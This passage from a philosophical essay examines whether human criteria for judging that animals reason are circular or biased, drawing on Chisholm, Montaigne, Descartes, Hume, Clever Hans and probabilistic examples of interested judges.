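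Chisholm admits that he has not refuted his opponents. He writes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and thinks the same is true of the sceptic and the methodist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reports Robert Amico's objection that Chisholm gives no good independent reason to prefer particularism. Chisholm replied that particularism at least allows philosophers to make progress.

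Amico's objection is serious in the theory of knowledge, where the sceptic disputes every starting point. It matters less in the debate about animals. To beg the question is to assume something one's opponent denies. The Stoics, Porphyry, Descartes and Montaigne all agreed that people sometimes reason and that stones do not, so they could start from there without begging the question.

The greater danger is that the undisputed reasoners are all human. Someone who collects only human examples, and looks for whatever they share and animals lack, will end up with a criterion that is circular by calibration. A good way to avoid this is to take clear cases of not reasoning from humans too. A person reasons when she works out where her keys are, but not when she sneezes, or when she means to go to the beach but drives to the office out of habit. An investigator can look for signs that distinguish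 these acts, such as whether the person changes course when circumstances change, and then check whether animals show those signs. She would then be choosing a criterion because it separates reasoning from habit in people, without relying on any difference between people and animals.

She might still miss a kind of reasoning that no human does, but her criterion would at least leave open whether a dog passed.

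### Circles that can expose a mistake

Another reply is that the reasoning is circular, but that circular reasoning can still be useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people start with their existing beliefs and revise them, dropping some and giving others more or less weight, until the beliefs fit together in the best available explanation. Any of the starting beliefs can be revised, including those about clear cases.

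In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided a circle much like Montaigne's. To check a thermometer he needed to know the true temperature, and to know the true temperature he needed a thermometer he could trust. He therefore checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so at most one of them could be right. Air thermometers continued to agree even when he varied how much air they held. This did not prove them right, since they might all have been wrong in the same way, but they could have failed the test, as the mercury thermometers did.

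Human beings can similarly use their own reason to find fault with human reason. In the 1960s the English psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, and gave them the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test the rule. Only about one person in ten got it right. Most chose the A, often with the 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, whereas a vowel on the back of the 7 would.

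Collins counts Montaigne's own prose as evidence against him, and concludes that Montaigne's attack on the boundary between humans and animals "appears self-refuting". But Montaigne mostly argued that animals reason too, and a well-written essay does not count against that. It would be a problem for him if he had denied that people reason. Collins's objection works better against the wheel, because there Montaigne used reason to argue that reason can never establish anything.

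### Four separate faults

A critic who calls a criterion "circular" because humans chose it may mean any of four faults. The last column of the table shows whether replacing the judge with a human who has nothing to gain would fix each fault.

| Fault | What the judge does | Example | Would a disinterested judge put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular by definition | Uses "reason" to mean whatever the favoured party has | Thomas de Bailly, for whom a reasoning dog would be a human being | No |
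| Circular by calibration | Chooses a sign because humans show it and others don't, then cites the result as proof of a difference | Someone who cites recursive grammar as proof that only humans reason | Not by itself |
| Relies on the faculty in dispute | Uses human reasoning to show that human reasoning is the proper standard | A Stoic who trusts our judgement over a dog's because we have reason | No |
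| Mere interest | Stands to gain from the verdict | A colonist who lives on Indian labour and judges whether Indians can reason | Yes |

Karl Steel gives an everyday example of circularity by definition in *On the Unsuitability of Human Dogs*. When people say "why can't you just be reasonable", they are often asking for agreement rather than thought. Someone who always used the word that way would count only people who agreed with him as reasonable, and would learn nothing about how well they draw inferences. Steel also complains that the scholastics' belief that animals lack reason was "not so much proved as it was maintained".

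Unlike the other faults, a judge's interest alone doesn't make reasoning circular. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. For example, if a man who wants to sell his house says that the roof is sound, a buyer would be reasoning badly to conclude from his wish to sell that the roof leaks.

When a seller vouches for his roof, the buyer would still be wise to climb up and look. His interest matters because she would be relying on his word, and it matters less the more she can check for herself. If he shows her photographs of the roof, she no longer has to trust his opinion, though he may have left out the bad corner. Descartes gave his arguments about speech in full, so readers can assess them without knowing whether he ate meat. But readers who have never watched an animal closely depend on other people's reports of what animals do, and someone with a stake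 may not report everything.

### What an interested verdict is worth

An example shows how much a judge's stake in the outcome can weaken a verdict. Suppose there are 200 kinds of creature, of which 100 have reason and 100 do not. A neutral judge correctly denies reason to 90 of the kinds that lack it and wrongly denies it to 10 that have it. An interested judge, who would like to use the animals, denies reason to 95 that lack it and 70 that have it.

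| Verdict | Neutral judge | Interested judge |
|---|---|---|
| "No reason" | 90 right out of 100 (90%) | 95 right out of 165 (58%) |
| "Has reason" | 90 right out of 100 (90%) | 30 right out of 35 (86%) |

When the interested judge says that a creature has no reason, the chance that he is right is only 58%, barely higher than before he spoke. When he says that it has reason, the chance is 86%, almost as high as for the neutral judge. He rarely gives a verdict against his interest, and when he does, it is usually because the evidence is strong. The same applies to a judge with the opposite stake. Herbert Terrace had hoped that the chimpanzee Nim would make sentences, so his conclusion that Nim did not deserves more weight than it would if he had set out to debunk ape language.

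Even the 58% is higher than 50%, so an interested judge's denial is weak evidence that an animal lacks reason. It is never evidence that the animal has reason, provided the judge denies reason at least somewhat more often when the animal lacks it. Exposing the motives of the Stoics or Descartes doesn't show that animals reason, though critics sometimes write as if it did. At most, it makes their testimony much weaker evidence and leaves the question about as open as it was before.

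The example also assumes a very strong bias. The shifts in the meat experiments were much smaller, though those experiments measured ratings, not yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a stake moves the neutral judge only slightly, so that he says "no reason" of 91 creatures that lack it and 13 that have it. His "no reason" verdicts would still be right about 88% of the time. The reliability of a verdict depends on how far the stake moved the judge, so showing that he had a stake is not enough. To find out how far it moved him, we need cases in which we know the right answer, or questions on which he had nothing to gain. *The Ruses of Reason*, by Paola Cavalieri, quotes an observation of the second kind: theorists who are scrupulous and impartial elsewhere tend to offer the first argument that occurs to them when the subject is animals. If that is true, the difference in how they argue is better evidence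 of bias than what they eat.

A long tradition of agreement makes up for the weakness of each verdict only to the extent that the judges' errors are independent, because a judge who repeats an earlier verdict adds no evidence for it. If ten interested judges each said "no reason" and their errors were independent, the chance that they were right would rise from 58% to about 95%. But the scholastics had read Augustine, Aristotle and one another, and they all had much the same stake, so their errors were unlikely to be independent.

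### Ten criteria and a coincidence

Even without bias, people may arrive at a misleading criterion if they try enough candidates. Human beings differ from other animals in many ways that have nothing to do with reason, such as having chins, which other apes lack. Suppose that each of ten possible criteria has a 20% chance of accidentally separating humans from all the animals in a comparison, and that the ten are independent. The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one does is about 89%.

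Someone who tries all ten and reports only the one that worked will seem to have found something important. Suppose that a real difference in reason between people and the animals would be certain to show up. If he had chosen a single criterion without knowing the results, a clean separation would multiply the odds of a real difference by 1/0.2, or 5. Starting from even odds, that gives a chance of 83%. If he tried ten and one of them worked, the odds are multiplied by only 1/0.89, or about 1.1, which gives 53%.

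The proposed criteria for reason are not independent. Speech, grammar and recursion overlap a great deal, so ten criteria offer fewer than ten separate chances of a coincidence. But philosophers have proposed many more than ten over two thousand years, and few recorded the ones they tried and gave up, so a reader who finds a single criterion in a book usually cannot tell how many others the writer considered.

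### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy for circularity by calibration is to fix the criterion before seeing the results, including which results would count for reason and which against. Aquinas took the uniformity of animals' behaviour as a sign that they lack reason. In the late 1940s the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that monkeys have no norms, because their behaviour is so changeable. According to *The Ruses of Reason*, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman replied that the monkeys' versatility followed a clear pattern, and that rigid behaviour like that of ants could never have led to humanity. Aquinas and Lévi-Strauss were asking different questions, and neither contradicted himself, but if both uniform and varied behaviour can count against an animal, nothing it does can count in its favour.

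Fixing a criterion in advance works best when the results are unknown, as with a new experimental task or a machine that nobody has built yet. Everyone already knows a good deal about what humans and dogs can do, so a philosopher who chose speech on Monday and tested it on Tuesday would have known the result when he chose it. Fixing the criterion can also leave people stuck with a bad one. Researchers who had promised to abide by the two-cup test would have had to ignore the discovery that an animal could pass it just by avoiding the empty cup. They should be free to replace a test for a reason that others can check, so long as they try the new one on fresh cases and on everyone who passed the old one, including people.

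Applying the criterion to humans too is easy and often informative. A rule that a being has reason only if it can solve Wason's card problem would exclude most university students. Cavalieri points out that people with severe intellectual disabilities lived in hospitals in Descartes's time. If Descartes had tried his language test on them, he would have had to give up either his claim that everyone can talk or his inference that a being that can't talk has no reason at all.

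This remedy can do harm if people forget that they are testing the criterion. When a person fails, it is sensible to suspect the criterion first. Jefferson instead found fault with the people he thought could not follow Euclid's geometry. The danger is greatest where protection depends on passing, because someone who accepts the Stoics' link between reason and justice may decide that he owes nothing to a human being who fails.

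The rule Buckner revived from Hume applies to explanations. In the *Treatise* (book 1, part 3, section 16), Hume bases it on the resemblance between animals' outward actions and ours, from which we judge what goes on inside them. If people and animals share a mental operation, he writes, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". He was objecting to philosophers who explained ordinary human thinking by reasoning too subtle for children and common people, let alone dogs. A child who has been burned avoids the fire, and so does a dog. Anyone who says that the child inferred the danger while the dog merely reacted has to point to some difference in what they do.

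Clever Hans shows why we need to compare enough behaviour before applying Hume's rule. A boy and a horse may both answer "seven" when someone asks for three plus four. If that counts as like behaviour, by Hume's rule we would have to conclude that the horse could add or that the boy was watching the questioner's head. But when the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse nearly always failed, while a boy who could add would still have given the right total. Their behaviour differed in the respect that mattered, so it could have different explanations. Hume's rule therefore cannot replace experiments, since it takes experiments to find out which behaviour is alike. The rule also doesn't favour animals. It requires one explanation for both parties but doesn't specify which, so someone could follow it by denying that the child inferred anything either.

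Another remedy is to use judges with opposed interests. Suppose the interested judge in the example sits with an opponent who has exactly the opposite bias, and their errors are independent. They would agree in 64 of 200 cases and be right in 57 of those, or 89%, so two badly biased judges who agree are almost as reliable as one neutral judge.

The drawback of using two judges with opposed interests is that they seldom agree. In 133 of the 200 cases, each would say what suited him, and we would learn nothing from the disagreement because the creatures in these cases would be evenly divided between those with reason and those without. In three more cases they would disagree because each spoke against his own interest, and we would learn nothing from those either. Something like this happened at Valladolid, where Sepúlveda and Las Casas argued at enormous length and the panel apparently never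 reached a joint verdict. It helps if the opponents agree in advance on an experiment and on what each result would mean, because the animal's behaviour can then settle the question. They may still share an assumption that neither questions, as Sepúlveda and Las Casas shared Aristotle's framework of natural slavery.

### No judge but a human

Under all these remedies, humans still choose the criteria, run the experiments and decide what the results mean, so Sextus's charge might seem to apply.

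Courts face a similar difficulty and manage reasonably well. Nobody thinks a judge in a murder trial is disqualified by being human, like the victim and the accused, but we do disqualify a judge who is the victim's brother. Changing the judge can't remove an interest that everyone shares, but many interests vary from person to person. A cattle farmer, a vegetarian and a crow researcher have different things to gain from a verdict on animal reason. Sextus himself says that a judge in no condition whatever would be absurd. Failing to meet a standard that no possible judge could meet does not make one judge worse than another.

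Language models are unlikely to be outside judges of what counts as reason. They learn from human writing, including writing about animals, so they are likely to pick up human criteria. Their developers also have a stake in what counts as reason in a machine.

Humans designed the four-cup task, but they could not make the parrot Griffin choose the right cup. Once an experimenter has committed to a prediction, the animal's behavior partly determines whether it is credited with reason, whatever the experimenter hoped for.

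Montaigne's deeper worry is that we may lack what we need to recognise another creature's abilities. He knew a gentleman who had been blind from birth, or nearly so, and who talked about sight like everyone else. When the man was handed his godchild, he said what a pretty face the child had. Montaigne suspected that the man did not understand what he was missing, and wondered whether all of humanity might lack some further sense without knowing it.

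A blind man can find out that other people have a sense he lacks. He can ask someone to say what is on a table across the room, then walk over and feel for himself. If she is right time after time without going near the table, she must have some way of knowing that he lacks. Scientists used similar means to discover that bats navigate by the echoes of their own high-pitched calls and that bees see ultraviolet light, though the scientists could neither hear the calls nor see the light.

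An investigator might likewise detect an unfamiliar kind of reason by its effects, if it helped an animal do things that instinct, habit and the known senses could not explain. But she would have to think of a situation in which it made a difference, and she might never do so. Human judges can therefore more easily show that a strange creature has reason than that it has none.
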